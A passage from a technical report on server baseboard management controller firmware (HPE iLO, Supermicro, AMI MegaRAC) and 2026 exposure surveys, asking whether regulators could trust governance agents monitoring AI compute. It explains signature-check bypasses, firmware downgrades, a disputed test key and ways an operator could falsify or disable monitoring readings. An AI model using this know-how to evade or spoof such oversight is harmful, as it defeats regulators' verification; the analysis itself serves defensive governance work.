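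The check itself can have flaws. In October 2018, HPE fixed a flaw in iLO 5 that the Black Hat presentation calls a "secure boot bypass". The flaw affected versions before 1.37, according to the HPE bulletin reproduced in AusCERT's *HPE Integrated Lights-Out 5 (iLO 5) Firmware Updates* (2018).

HPE gave this flaw a much lower severity score than the one from 2017, but the scores are a poor guide to what an operator under inspection could do:

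| Flaw | Firmware affected | CVSS version 3 score | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12542 | iLO 4 before 2.53 | 9.8 | Access to the controller over a network |
| CVE-2018-7078 | iLO 4 before 2.60 and iLO 5 before 1.30 | 7.2 | An administrator account |
| CVE-2018-7113 | iLO 5 before 1.37 | 6.4 | Physical access to the server |

The two later flaws have lower severity scores partly because exploiting them requires an administrator account or physical access to the server, which few outsiders have. The operator has both from the start. A verifier who set deadlines for security fixes by severity score would therefore allow the most time to fix the flaws that the operator can exploit most easily.

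### Old firmware with a valid signature

A startup check that verifies only the firmware's signature will still accept an old, vulnerable version, because HPE signed it when it was current. An attacker could reinstall that version on an iLO 5 controller and exploit the flaw that a later update fixed. Eclypsium therefore considered Gen10 servers exposed to implants despite their hardware root of trust.

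Gen10 servers have a setting that blocks downgrades, but it is off by default. In *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file from a Dutch group that warns owners of vulnerable systems, Hulshof advised administrators to turn it on. Many may prefer to leave it off, since downgrading is a quick way to recover from a faulty update.

A verifier could require the setting, but would again need evidence from outside the controller, because altered firmware could misreport the setting as easily as the version number. The operator's administrators must also be unable to turn it off, or they could enable it only for inspections.

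A check at startup also does not detect code that an attacker later runs in the controller's memory without changing the stored firmware. Restarting the controller would remove this code, but it might run for months without a restart. Operators could restart their controllers every week, though an attacker could use the same flaw to return. HPE's *Embedded compute security* now advertises "continuously verified trust" for iLO. A verifier would need to know what the controller checks while it is running, and how often.

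These weaknesses matter more to a regulator than iLOBleed itself, because Gen8 and Gen9 servers are old and unlikely to host a large training run. Most of HPE's current servers have iLO 7, three generations after the iLO 4 in those machines.

### How common such implants are

One documented case gives almost no information about how many others exist. Amnpardaz examined these controllers because servers were losing their data. An implant that only copied information, or only falsified power readings, would have given nobody a reason to look. Security programs on the host cannot inspect iLO's firmware, and few owners have the tools or knowledge to do so.

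Internet scans cannot reliably detect implants like iLOBleed. Eclypsium found 7,799 HPE controllers reachable from the internet, and 44 of them showed obvious signs of ransomware on their login pages, where the attackers wanted victims to see them. A scan would probably have classified a controller with iLOBleed as healthy and up to date, because it would have read the false version number.

Inspectors would have to read the firmware from a random sample of controllers, though not a very large one. If they examined 300 and found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the controllers in that population had an implant that their method could detect. But in a fleet of 10,000 servers, nearly 100 controllers could still be altered.

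## How Supermicro's firmware signature checks were bypassed

Supermicro signs the firmware for its BMCs, and its newer boards also have a root of trust that checks the firmware at startup. In 2025 and early 2026, the company disclosed five flaws that let an administrator install altered firmware despite the signature check. Two of them also bypassed the root of trust. An operator under inspection already has the administrator account that an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

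These flaws are unrelated to Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report of malicious chips on Supermicro boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied that report in statements reproduced in TinkerTry's *Supermicro, Amazon, and Apple respond to Bloomberg Businessweek*.

### How the controller checks an update

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes a check that works in broadly the same way on many Supermicro boards. When an administrator uploads a firmware image, the firmware already running on the controller does the following:

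1. It reads the manufacturer's public key from its own flash memory and the signature from the uploaded image.
2. It reads a table in the image that lists the regions of the new firmware and their positions. The regions include the bootloader, which starts the controller, the kernel, which is the core of its Linux system, and the file system, which holds its other programs.
3. It joins the signed regions together and calculates one hash of them.
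4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the hash. If it does, the controller installs the image.

Any change to a hashed region would therefore require a new signature from the holder of the manufacturer's private key.

Boards with a root of trust check the firmware a second time, each time the controller starts. *Repeatable Failures* (2024), an analysis by the firmware-security company Binarly, traces this check in the firmware for the R12SPD-R board. Code built into the controller chip should check a small first bootloader, using public keys in write-once memory. The first bootloader checks the main one, which then checks the kernel and file system. These checks should catch altered firmware that reached the flash memory without passing the update check, for example because someone wrote to the flash chip directly.

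### Letting the image choose what to check

The weakness was in the table of regions. It was part of the uploaded image, so whoever prepared the image could influence which data the controller hashed:

```
Sound check:
list the controller trusts -> regions to hash -> hash -> compare with signature

Flawed check:
list in the uploaded image -> regions to hash -> hash -> compare with signature
```

The cryptography works correctly in both versions, but in the flawed one an image could contain genuine signed data for the controller to hash and different code for it to run. The hash would match the signature, so the controller would accept the image.

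A sound check must confirm that the data it hashed are the data that will run. The controller could keep its own fixed list of regions to hash, or verify the image's list before using it.

Nobody needed Supermicro's private key to exploit this weakness. A regulator could therefore guard the key perfectly and still lose control of the firmware.

### Two rounds of fixes that failed

Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2025 lists affected boards from the X11 to X14 generations and the fixed firmware for each.

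The fix restricted where regions could be and which ones could count as signed, but the controller still searched the uploaded image for the list of regions. Binarly found that an altered image could satisfy the new rules (CVE-2025-7937). It also found a similar weakness, CVE-2025-6198, in boards that use a different type of list. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of September 2025 names 33 boards affected by CVE-2025-7937 and nearly 100 products affected by CVE-2025-6198.

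Binarly then bypassed both of the September fixes. It reported the first bypass on 16 October 2025, about four weeks after the earlier flaws became public (Binarly, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2026). In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) found that on one board, Supermicro had removed the restrictions from its January fix when it added the new ones. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2026 covers the latest two flaws and their fixes.

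| Flaw | Finder | Disclosed, with fixes | Main board generations affected | Result of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | NVIDIA | January 2025 | X11 to X14 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-7937 | Binarly | September 2025 | X11 and X12 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly | September 2025 | X12 to X14 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-12006 | Binarly | January 2026 | X11 and X12 | Binarly considers it effective |
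| CVE-2025-12007 | Binarly | January 2026 | X13 and X14 | Binarly considers it effective |

An attacker with high privileges can use any of the five flaws to replace the controller's firmware with an altered version that survives a restart. Binarly sells a tool for finding firmware flaws, so it benefits from publicity about them, but Supermicro confirmed each of these findings. Supermicro knew of no malicious use, but as iLOBleed showed, owners may not notice altered firmware unless it causes visible damage.

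Ivanov tested the January 2026 fixes on two boards and concluded that they had finally solved the problem. On the older type, the controller now checks that the list it used is the one the signature covers. On the newer type, it accepts only a fixed layout, so an altered image can no longer leave important regions out of the hash.

He had two remaining concerns. The first was that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures, and the updated controllers reject them only because their layout breaks the new rules. The second was that on the newer board he tested, the X13SEM-F, the added check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, while the earlier check ran in a protected environment on the same chip. Someone with full control of the operating system might therefore be able to bypass the new check.

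CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, later discovered that an administrator could run commands on the underlying system through the controller's email settings, which might give them that control. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of June 2026 warns that this could permanently compromise the controller. The flaw is not in the signature check, and the X13SEM-F is not among the affected boards. But CoreWeave's discovery suggests that a large operator of AI servers may employ people who can find such flaws.

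### A root of trust that stopped at the bootloader

The startup check should have limited the damage from a faulty update check. To test this, Ivanov changed a small part of the kernel in firmware for the X13SEM-F, which has a root of trust according to Supermicro's documentation. The controller installed the image and ran the altered kernel, because at startup it checked only the bootloader, which was genuine.

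The R12SPD-R firmware that Binarly examined in 2024 also contains code to check the kernel and file system, so which parts are checked apparently varies between boards. This would matter for a governance agent because it would be a program in the file system, where a root of trust that stops at the bootloader would not protect it.

Product descriptions do not reveal this limit. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* lists secure boot, secure updates, automatic recovery and rollback prevention as parts of its root of trust. Yet Ivanov downgraded the X13SEM-F from firmware version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. A regulator would need to know which regions each board checks at startup, which older versions it accepts and whether its root of trust is switched on. Ivanov advises administrators to enable the root of trust where the hardware supports it, which implies some boards run without it.

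The January 2026 fixes changed the update check, but Ivanov does not mention any change to the startup check. If the X13SEM-F still checks only its bootloader at startup, an operator could open the server and write an altered kernel directly to the flash memory, bypassing the improved update check. X11 boards have no hardware root of trust, so they would have even less to stop altered firmware from running.

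### The disputed test key

Binarly and Supermicro also disagree about one of the keys used by the root of trust. Binarly found that some Supermicro firmware accepts signatures from a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which the company created for testing. Anyone who obtained the private half of this key might be able to sign altered firmware that would pass the startup check.

Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* gives the issue a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 and lists 26 boards that are affected or likely to be. Binarly reported it on 5 June 2024. On 2 July, Supermicro declined to treat it as a vulnerability, and Binarly published its findings that September.

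In a presentation the same year, Matrosov and Pagani (2024), in *PKfail*, responded to Supermicro's arguments one by one:

| Supermicro's argument | Binarly's position |
|---|---|
| Nobody has leaked the private key | Agrees |
| The key is strong enough to meet US government standards | Agrees |
| The controller first checks the whole image with the production key alone | Possible, but unconfirmed |
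| Supermicro protects the test key as carefully as the production key | Disagrees |

Binarly doubted the last claim partly because the production key appeared to come from a dedicated security device and the test key did not. The test key's certificate is also valid for almost 50 years, until 2070, while the production key's certificate is valid for 15 years.

The third argument matters most, because checking the whole image with the production key would make the test key much less dangerous. Binarly could not confirm that this check exists without reading the controller chip's built-in code and write-once memory. Ivanov later pointed out that CVE-2025-6198 shows why Supermicro should not rely on one check to make up for a weakness in another. At that time, the latest X13SEM-F firmware still accepted the test key.

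Test keys sometimes leak. Matrosov and Pagani describe an AMI test key that computer manufacturers had used since 2018 to protect their products' startup. The private key appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in January 2023, and copies remained there until June.

A leaked key can be hard to replace if the hardware stores it permanently. Binarly (2025) found that new firmware was still using leaked Intel Boot Guard keys years after the leaks, because manufacturers cannot easily update the key information once they have fused it into a device. A governance scheme that depended on such a key would have to keep it secret for as long as the servers remained useful.

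### What administrator access means for a verifier

These flaws are less urgent for an ordinary company because exploiting them requires administrator access. The Hacker News (2025) reported medium-severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the two September flaws, although Supermicro's bulletin rates both 7.2, which is high. As with the iLO flaws, both sources' scores would understate the risk from an operator under inspection.

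The affected products include boards for AI servers, such as the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro's *Security Center* lists in connection with AMD's MI300X GPU. An operator with a cluster of these servers could have removed a governance agent or falsified its readings.

The attack would also have been easy to repeat, because an administrator could send one altered image to 1,000 identical servers over the management network, with no physical work such as moving a jumper on each one.

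Even if a verifier had made an operator install every 2025 security fix as soon as Supermicro released it, the signature check on the boards Ivanov tested could still have been bypassed until the January 2026 release. The verifier's records would have shown a fully updated fleet the whole time.

Even choosing the minimum version would have been difficult. For the X12STW-F board, Supermicro's bulletin lists 01.05.29 as the first version with the January 2025 fix, while Ivanov says it was 01.06.17. An operator could also have delayed an update and used a flaw that was already public, since Binarly published demonstration images for all four flaws it found.

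The January 2026 update might not repair a controller that someone has already altered, because altered firmware could fake the update, as iLOBleed did. For servers in use before the update, a verifier would need evidence from outside the controller's firmware that the new version was running.

### Whether attestation would hold against the owner

The best response to these flaws is remote attestation. A separate component, such as a root-of-trust chip like the one on Cloudflare's Argus module, would send the verifier a signed hash of the firmware. It would then matter much less if the BMC's own update check accepted the wrong image.

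This could have exposed the altered firmware in all five cases, but only if the hash covered everything the controller ran. A hash of the bootloader alone would not have detected Ivanov's altered kernel. The separate chip would also need its own list of regions to hash, because relying on a list from the firmware image would repeat Supermicro's mistake.

*Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, a design document for the chip on Supermicro's newer boards, proposes a related arrangement in which the owner could replace the manufacturer's signing key with its own, but a Trusted Platform Module would record which key the controller had used. A verifier could then learn through attestation that the owner had taken control of the firmware, but could not prevent it.

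Supermicro's *Security Center* lists remote attestation among its products' features, and a Trusted Platform Module for the BMC on some models. These are the right components for such a scheme, but the list doesn't show that they would withstand an owner with administrator access, physical possession of the server and plenty of time.

AMD's SEV-SNP offers some indirect evidence. This processor feature is designed to protect a cloud customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, even from the hypervisor, the operator's software that runs it. The *Security Center* lists several flaws in this protection since 2024:

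- A malicious hypervisor might decrypt a virtual machine's memory after the machine had shut down.
- An administrator could load unauthorised low-level processor code and remove the protection.
- A malicious hypervisor could corrupt the table that controls access to memory while the protection was starting up.

Supermicro describes another flaw that could let a hypervisor corrupt a customer's data, but the attack depends on precise timing. AMD and Supermicro released fixes for these problems, and some of the attacks require considerable skill. SEV-SNP therefore makes an operator's attack harder, but it has needed repeated repairs. Measuring BMC firmware is a much simpler task, so a chip that does only that might have fewer flaws, though the five Supermicro cases show that engineers can get this wrong too.

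A regulator could get better evidence by paying an independent laboratory to attack common AI servers under the conditions an operator would have. The laboratory would need administrator accounts, permission to open the servers and several months to work. It would also need the controller chip's built-in code and the contents of its write-once memory, which Binarly lacked. Supermicro could supply both under a confidentiality agreement, and doing so would also settle the dispute over the test key.

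## AMI MegaRAC, where one flaw reached many manufacturers

A flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to other companies, affected servers from several manufacturers, including HPE, Asus and Lenovo, whereas Supermicro's faulty signature checks affected only its own boards. AMI announced a fix in March 2025, but each manufacturer had to adapt it before its customers could install it. Attackers were using the flaw by late June.

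### How MegaRAC becomes another company's firmware

AMI sells its firmware to server manufacturers. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) lists AMD, Ampere, ASRock, Asus, Arm, Dell, Gigabyte and HPE among the manufacturers known to have used MegaRAC. Some of them also have their own BMC firmware. HPE uses iLO in most of its servers but MegaRAC in some models, and Dell uses iDRAC in its servers and MegaRAC in some of its switches.

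In Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #54* (2025), the firm's researchers describe AMI's version as something like a reference design. Each manufacturer adapts it to its own hardware, sometimes redesigns the web page, and gives the result its own version number, so an administrator may not know that a server runs MegaRAC.

A manufacturer that avoids MegaRAC may still depend on AMI for the host's boot firmware. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) responds to the AMI advisory that announced the MegaRAC flaw, but covers only a boot firmware flaw.

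### A login check that an outsider could skip

The MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, allowed a request from elsewhere on the network to pass as one from the host server. The host's operating system can reach the BMC over an internal connection called the Redfish Host Interface, and the firmware may let it in without a password. MegaRAC identified requests from the host by an address in the request, which the sender could set.

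Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the firm's researchers used the flaw to create an administrator account on HPE firmware without logging in. Vlad Babkin, who found the flaw, called it one of the easiest bugs to exploit. Eclypsium scored the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS version 3 for controllers connected to the internet, and 9.6 for those reachable only from a nearby network.

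An administrator account on the controller opens the way to much more serious attacks, though researchers have demonstrated only some of them:

| What an attacker could do | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Create an administrator account | Eclypsium did this on HPE firmware |
| Shut the server down each time it starts | Babkin demonstrated this with earlier MegaRAC flaws |
| Take over the host's operating system | NVIDIA did this from a controller running MegaRAC |
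| Make the controller or other motherboard parts unusable by corrupting their firmware | Eclypsium lists this as possible |
| Damage hardware with too high a voltage | Eclypsium lists this as possible but describes no test |

Babkin's shutdown attack needed about three lines of script once he could run code on the controller. It turned the server off within ten seconds of each start, before the boot firmware had finished loading. He pointed out that an attacker could set it to begin on the same date across a whole data centre. The owner would then have to disconnect the affected servers and rewrite their flash chips.

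The flaw affected the kind of server that a governance agent would monitor. HPE's Cray XD670 holds eight NVIDIA GPUs, and the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025) lists all versions of the server's BMC firmware before 1.19 as vulnerable. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical XD670. It also found the flaw in an Asus server's firmware, which it ran in an emulator, and in an ASRock Rack device's code.

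The flaw also works from the host, so a cloud company monitoring its tenants would have been exposed too. A tenant renting a whole unpatched server could have created an administrator account on its BMC and changed the settings an agent relied on. With another flaw that let it run code on the BMC, the tenant might also have reached the management network and other customers' servers. Some BMCs let the owner turn off the host's access, but according to Babkin, others do not.

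### From AMI's fix to each manufacturer's update

MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw, shows that AMI reserved a CVE number for it on 28 November 2024. This is the earliest dated step, and Eclypsium had presumably found the flaw by then.

| Date | Event | Days from AMI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2024 | AMI reserves the CVE number | 103 before |
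| 29 January 2025 | Date of HPE's corrected firmware | 41 before |
| 11 March 2025 | AMI announces the flaw and its fix | 0 |
| 12 to 28 March 2025 | Dates on Asus's update files | 1 to 17 after |
| By 18 March 2025 | HPE publishes its bulletin | At most 7 after |
| 17 April 2025 | Lenovo releases its update | 37 after |
| 23 April 2025 | Asus announces updates for four boards | 43 after |
| 25 June 2025 | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw as exploited | 106 after |
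| 16 July 2025 | Deadline for US federal agencies to act | 127 after |

HPE was among the fastest to fix the flaw. Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) dates the corrected firmware to 29 January, so AMI must have told HPE about the flaw before announcing it publicly. Eclypsium's report still describes the vulnerable version 1.17 as the latest, so customers may not have been able to download the corrected firmware that early. TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers* dates HPE's bulletin to 20 March, but the UAE alert cited it two days earlier.

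Other manufacturers took longer. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) described updates as still "slowly trickling out" in late April. *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, a Slashdot post by itwbennett quoting that article, gives the date of Lenovo's update and the dates on Asus's files. Nobody has confirmed when Asus put those files online, and Toulas (2025) did not report Asus's announcement until 23 April. The four boards in that announcement did not include the server on which Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw.

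According to Ars Technica's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, Eclypsium's March disclosure included working attack code. Owners of affected Lenovo servers therefore had no patch for about a month after the attack was published. Lenovo's update had been available for 69 days when CISA listed the flaw, but owners still had to install it.

An operator cannot apply AMI's fix directly. AMI delivers it to manufacturers, and its standard firmware lacks the changes that make a particular board's sensors, fans and power controls work. Each manufacturer has to merge the fix into its own version, test it on each affected model and sign the new image so the controllers will accept it. The operator then has to schedule downtime for the update, which is awkward during a long training run.

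In the meantime, an operator can restrict access to the management network. This protects the controllers from outsiders but does not protect a verifier from the operator.

A verifier would also struggle to write a simple rule for which versions have the fix. AMI corrected the flaw in MegaRAC 12.7 and 13.5, but HPE's corrected firmware is version 1.19, and the corrected firmware for the four Asus boards has four different version numbers. The verifier would need a list covering every model, including old ones that their manufacturers will never fix. Babkin thinks the only precise way to find out whether a controller has the flaw is to try to exploit it.

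Eclypsium released a test of this kind in July 2025. Over a year later, Tenable's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Authentication Bypass by Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2024-54085)* still listed Tenable's own check as in development. As with tests for implants like iLOBleed, a passing result would not prove that the firmware was unaltered.

### What is known about the attacks

CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". It did not identify the attackers or victims, or describe any damage. A week later, Eclypsium's researchers said they had no evidence pointing to a particular group or country. One of them had asked a language model who was likely responsible, and its output listed several Chinese groups, but this was speculation.

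Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that no BMC flaw had appeared in the catalogue before. Babkin suggested that attackers may have found BMCs hard to reach, because careful data centres keep them on separate networks, or that earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

iLOBleed supports the second explanation, because attackers had tampered with HPE's controllers about five years earlier. The catalogue also covers only flaws that have a CVE number and, in most cases, a fix. A state that had found its own way into a common BMC would try to keep it secret, so a verifier could not treat a flaw's absence from the catalogue as a sign of safety.

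Federal agencies had 21 days to apply the manufacturer's remedy or, if there was none, stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw. Eclypsium's researchers doubted that all agencies would install the update in time. A regulator that set a similar deadline for AI companies would need to count it from the day each manufacturer released its update, or it would penalise the companies for their suppliers' delays.

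### How NVIDIA's researchers reached the host

NVIDIA's security researchers had examined the same firmware two years earlier on one of the company's own machines. Without the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA names AMI as the firmware's supplier, and the DEF CON listing for the researchers' talk, *Breaking BMC* (2023), identifies the product as MegaRAC.

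Some of the flaws helped an attacker get into the controller. At login, the firmware compared the username with the stored names one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. The researchers could therefore use the response time to tell how many characters were correct and work out a whole username. They could then use a weakness in IPMI, known since 2013, to get a hash of that user's password and test guesses against it on their own computers.

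Another flaw let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. It was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked several protections standard in modern software.

Once they controlled the BMC, the researchers used its remote console to change the host's boot settings and get a command line on the host's operating system without a username or password. Secure Boot, which allows the host to start only approved software, was off on this machine. They also found that the BMC could write directly to the flash chip holding the host's boot firmware, and used this to turn Secure Boot off. The host's disk was not encrypted, so they could also read its contents.

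NVIDIA warns of the risk to other servers but does not report an experiment demonstrating it. Eclypsium's researchers explain that an attack could spread because controllers in a data centre often share a management network, so a compromised one can send the same malicious requests to the others. Attacking a thousand controllers this way would take about as much effort as attacking one. Babkin recommends blocking all traffic between BMCs and treating any attempt to send it as a sign that the sender is compromised.

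A governance agent on this firmware would have been easy to undermine. The firmware encrypted its users' passwords but stored the encryption keys beside them, and an intruder could have copied the agent's signing key if it had been stored the same way.

One undocumented function let anyone with a BMC login, including the operator, read and change the memory of the running IPMI program. The operator could have used it to falsify the readings that program reported. The firmware in the flash chip would not have changed, so a signed hash of it would not have revealed the tampering.

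AMI has fixed the flaws that NVIDIA reported, but those fixes also had to pass through the manufacturers. On a controller that never received them, an attacker could use the 2025 bypass to create an account, then run code by exploiting one of the flaws NVIDIA reported.

### One agent for many brands

If AMI added a governance agent to its standard firmware, every manufacturer that uses MegaRAC could adopt it without writing its own. A regulator could agree on one design with one supplier, and independent experts would have one program to inspect. The agent would not cover servers that run iLO, iDRAC or Supermicro's firmware. An agent added to OpenBMC could similarly reach the companies that use it, with the same risk of shared flaws.

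The governance agent would reach servers by the same route as AMI's security fix. Lenovo took 37 days to release an update that its customers had good reason to want, since it fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. Customers might not want a governance agent, so without a legal requirement, manufacturers would have little reason to hurry. Every later correction to the agent would go through the same process.

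The cost of sharing is that one flaw could disable the agent on every brand. How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Suppose AI servers are divided equally among five types of firmware, and in any year each type has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would let someone disable the agent unnoticed. The table compares this with a single shared firmware that has the same 20% chance, assuming that flaws in the five types are independent:

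| | Five types of firmware | One shared firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of servers exposed | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that every server is exposed | 0.03% | 20% |
| Chance that at least one type is exposed | 67% | 20% |

An outsider who wanted to disable agents everywhere would have a far better chance if servers shared firmware. But an operator under inspection needs a flaw only in its own servers, and it chooses which servers to buy. With five types available, it could find the weakest and fill its data centre with it. Variety would help this operator unless the regulator could exclude brands with poor security.

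The 20% chance might differ between the two cases. Shared firmware should become safer over time because it attracts more attention from researchers, but Eclypsium disclosed serious flaws in MegaRAC in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Network World reported that Eclypsium found the 2025 flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar login bypass from 2023. Eclypsium could not tell whether that fix had been incomplete or a later change had introduced the new flaw. Some of MegaRAC's source code leaked in 2021, so attackers may also have studied it closely.

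Shared firmware is easiest to justify for an agent that only observes. If a flaw disabled the agent, the verifier would lose readings until manufacturers released a fix, but could rely on inspections and electricity meters in the meantime. An agent that controls power is more dangerous, because an attacker who found a shared flaw could turn off the servers of many competing companies at once. Separate licensing programs for each type of firmware would limit that damage, but would give a dishonest operator more weak points to choose from.

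A monitoring scheme could also create a new route for attacks. If a verifier's computer could connect to the BMCs of every large AI company, an intruder who took it over could use a flaw like CVE-2024-54085 against all of them. Eclypsium's researchers recommend that only a few dedicated gateway machines communicate with BMCs. The agent's reports could pass through such a gateway, as licence requests would in the power-on scheme, so the verifier would not need to connect directly to a BMC.

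## How many deployed controllers are exposed or unpatched in 2026

In 2026 surveys, the security companies Lava and runZero each found about 24,000 BMCs reachable over the internet that give out material for guessing their passwords. Neither survey set out to sample AI clusters, so exposure there is much less certain.

### Lava's scan of the public internet

On 6 May 2026, Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the internet, more than 14,000 of them in the United States, The Hacker News reported. Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and most of the controllers were Supermicro's, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

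Of these controllers, 24,650 returned a hash derived from an account's password without requiring a login. An attacker can test guesses against such a hash on their own computers, without causing failed logins on the BMC. Lava considered more than 30% of the hashes recoverable using public password lists and the known formats of factory passwords. On 2,340 controllers, a named account such as ADMIN had a password from a public list.

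A unique factory password can still be weak. Supermicro prints a different one on each chassis, but it is always ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, for about $16 at $2 per GPU-hour. HPE's shorter factory passwords took 32 seconds. At the Supermicro rate, a random 16-character password of letters and digits would take tens of billions of years.

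Lava also tested two servers at a US GPU server rental company that permits such testing. Both had current Supermicro boards and still used their factory passwords. The researchers reported the exposure without logging in, and the company closed it. BTW Media points out that this is evidence about only those two systems.

Supermicro told Lava it would consider stronger default passwords for future hardware. HPE sent only an automated acknowledgement, according to Techzine. Servers already in use will keep their factory passwords until someone changes them.

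### Why a firmware update cannot fix the password weakness

The weakness, CVE-2013-4786, is part of the IPMI 2.0 standard. The Hacker News dates that standard to February 2024, but SC Media correctly gives 2004. A login works as follows:

1. The administrator's program asks to open a session, and the two sides agree on algorithms.
2. The program names an account.
3. The BMC replies with a code calculated from that account's password and other values that both sides know.
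4. The program returns its own code to prove that it knows the password.

The BMC sends a code that lets a management program check that it has reached the right machine. It sends this code before the program has authenticated, so anyone who can connect to the BMC can get it. Every controller that follows the standard does this, and one that omitted the code might not work with standard management programs. Dell says there is no patch for this.

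Supermicro tried to stop the disclosure with a built-in password, but this created another way around the login, Network World reported.

The standard also prevents a BMC from storing its IPMI passwords as one-way hashes, because the BMC needs the password itself to calculate the code. Moore found that Supermicro encrypts the stored passwords with one key shared by all its firmware of this type. Lenovo uses a different key for each board and keeps it in a protected chip. A governance agent's signing key would need protection like Lenovo's.

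### What runZero's figures count

In August 2026, runZero co-founder HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in products from 31 manufacturers. Some of these are in remote-management equipment other than BMCs, such as products from Lantronix and Eaton. His team rated 23 of the vulnerabilities critical or high, and most of the 123 require a valid login to exploit. The team had drafted 35 advisories covering eight of the manufacturers.

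Press reports gave several figures for the number of exposed controllers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported 86,000 on the internet, 54% of them vulnerable, and more than 120,000 on internal networks, 29% of them critically vulnerable. Network World reported 51,000 devices answering IPMI. Most of these figures have a close match in Moore's slides:

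| Press figure | Closest figure in Moore's slides | What the slides count |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 devices | 50,945 | Devices on the public internet that answered IPMI |
| 86,000 exposed BMCs | 82,455 or 83,659 | BMCs found on the public internet, whether or not they answered IPMI |
| 54% vulnerable | None | Not established |
| Over 120,000 internal BMCs | 130,430 | BMCs in a sample of private company networks |
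| 29% critically vulnerable | 37,493, or 29% | Devices in that sample rated as a critical risk |

It is unclear what the 54% measures. TechRadar describes it as the share with at least one of Moore's new flaws, while Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* describes it as the share with a critical one. Moore's slides rate 28,532 internet-connected devices as critical risks. Even if all of those devices were BMCs, they would make up only about 35% of the BMCs.

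Spider's Web also reports that 75,000 exposed controllers still have the 2013 password weakness. Moore's slides give 23,288 in one place and 24,129 in another, both close to Lava's 24,650. This agreement makes the lower figure more credible, although both surveys used Shodan, so they are not fully independent.

The number of devices that someone could take over without a password is more useful than the total number exposed:

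| | Public internet | Private networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Disclosed a password hash | 19% | 47% |
| Open to takeover without a password, using earlier flaws | 2% | 8% |
| Open to takeover without a password, including Moore's findings | 23% | 29% |

The internet percentages are probably too low. About 22% of the machines that answered Moore's scan appeared to be honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. He counted them in the total without testing them for flaws. Without them, the 23% would become about 29%, the same as on private networks.

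Moore's DEF CON slides give somewhat different figures, which rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on private networks. These figures include default and weak passwords, which may explain why they start higher.

Moore's team found flaws that already existed at the time of the first measurement, so a controller that passed a careful inspection in June might have failed the same inspection in August without having become any weaker. A verifier therefore could not treat one successful security test as lasting evidence.

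More discoveries are likely because language models did much of the work, helping the team examine 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers in about a month. But the team tested only nine physical servers, covering five server models from two manufacturers. Many of the findings therefore rest on code analysis or emulation, and some of the vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit on real machines.

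The number of controllers on the internet may have fallen over the longer term, but estimates depend heavily on the method. Dark Reading's *New Gaping Security Holes Found Exposing Servers* reported Moore's 2013 estimate that about 300,000 servers were at serious risk, while a university census that year counted 100,000 exposed controllers.

### The types of flaw

Moore sorted the main defects into seven classes:

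| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Confused login state | The controller loses track of which login steps a user has completed |
| Checks chosen by the sender | An incoming message determines whether the controller checks its signature or encryption |
| Command injection | The controller runs text from a user as a command |
| Built-in keys and passwords | Every copy of the firmware contains the same secret |
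| Length errors | The controller miscalculates the size of incoming data and overwrites its own memory |
| Denial of service | A request makes the controller stop working |
| Injection through newer interfaces | A Redfish or web request contains commands that the controller should not run |

Supermicro's signature check had a weakness similar to the second class, because the uploaded image influenced which of its own regions the controller checked. The code that reads PLDM messages from components also had length errors, so a faulty or counterfeit component might attack the controller during inventory.

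Some controllers restore their settings from a backup file without checking a signature, and an altered file could make the controller run added code at every start. Moore's team demonstrated this on about four generations of one manufacturer's products. The attack would be particularly useful to an operator who wanted to interfere with a governance agent. It does not change the firmware, so a signed hash of the firmware alone would not reveal the added code. A verifier would also need measurements of the stored settings.

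### The OpenBMC disclosures

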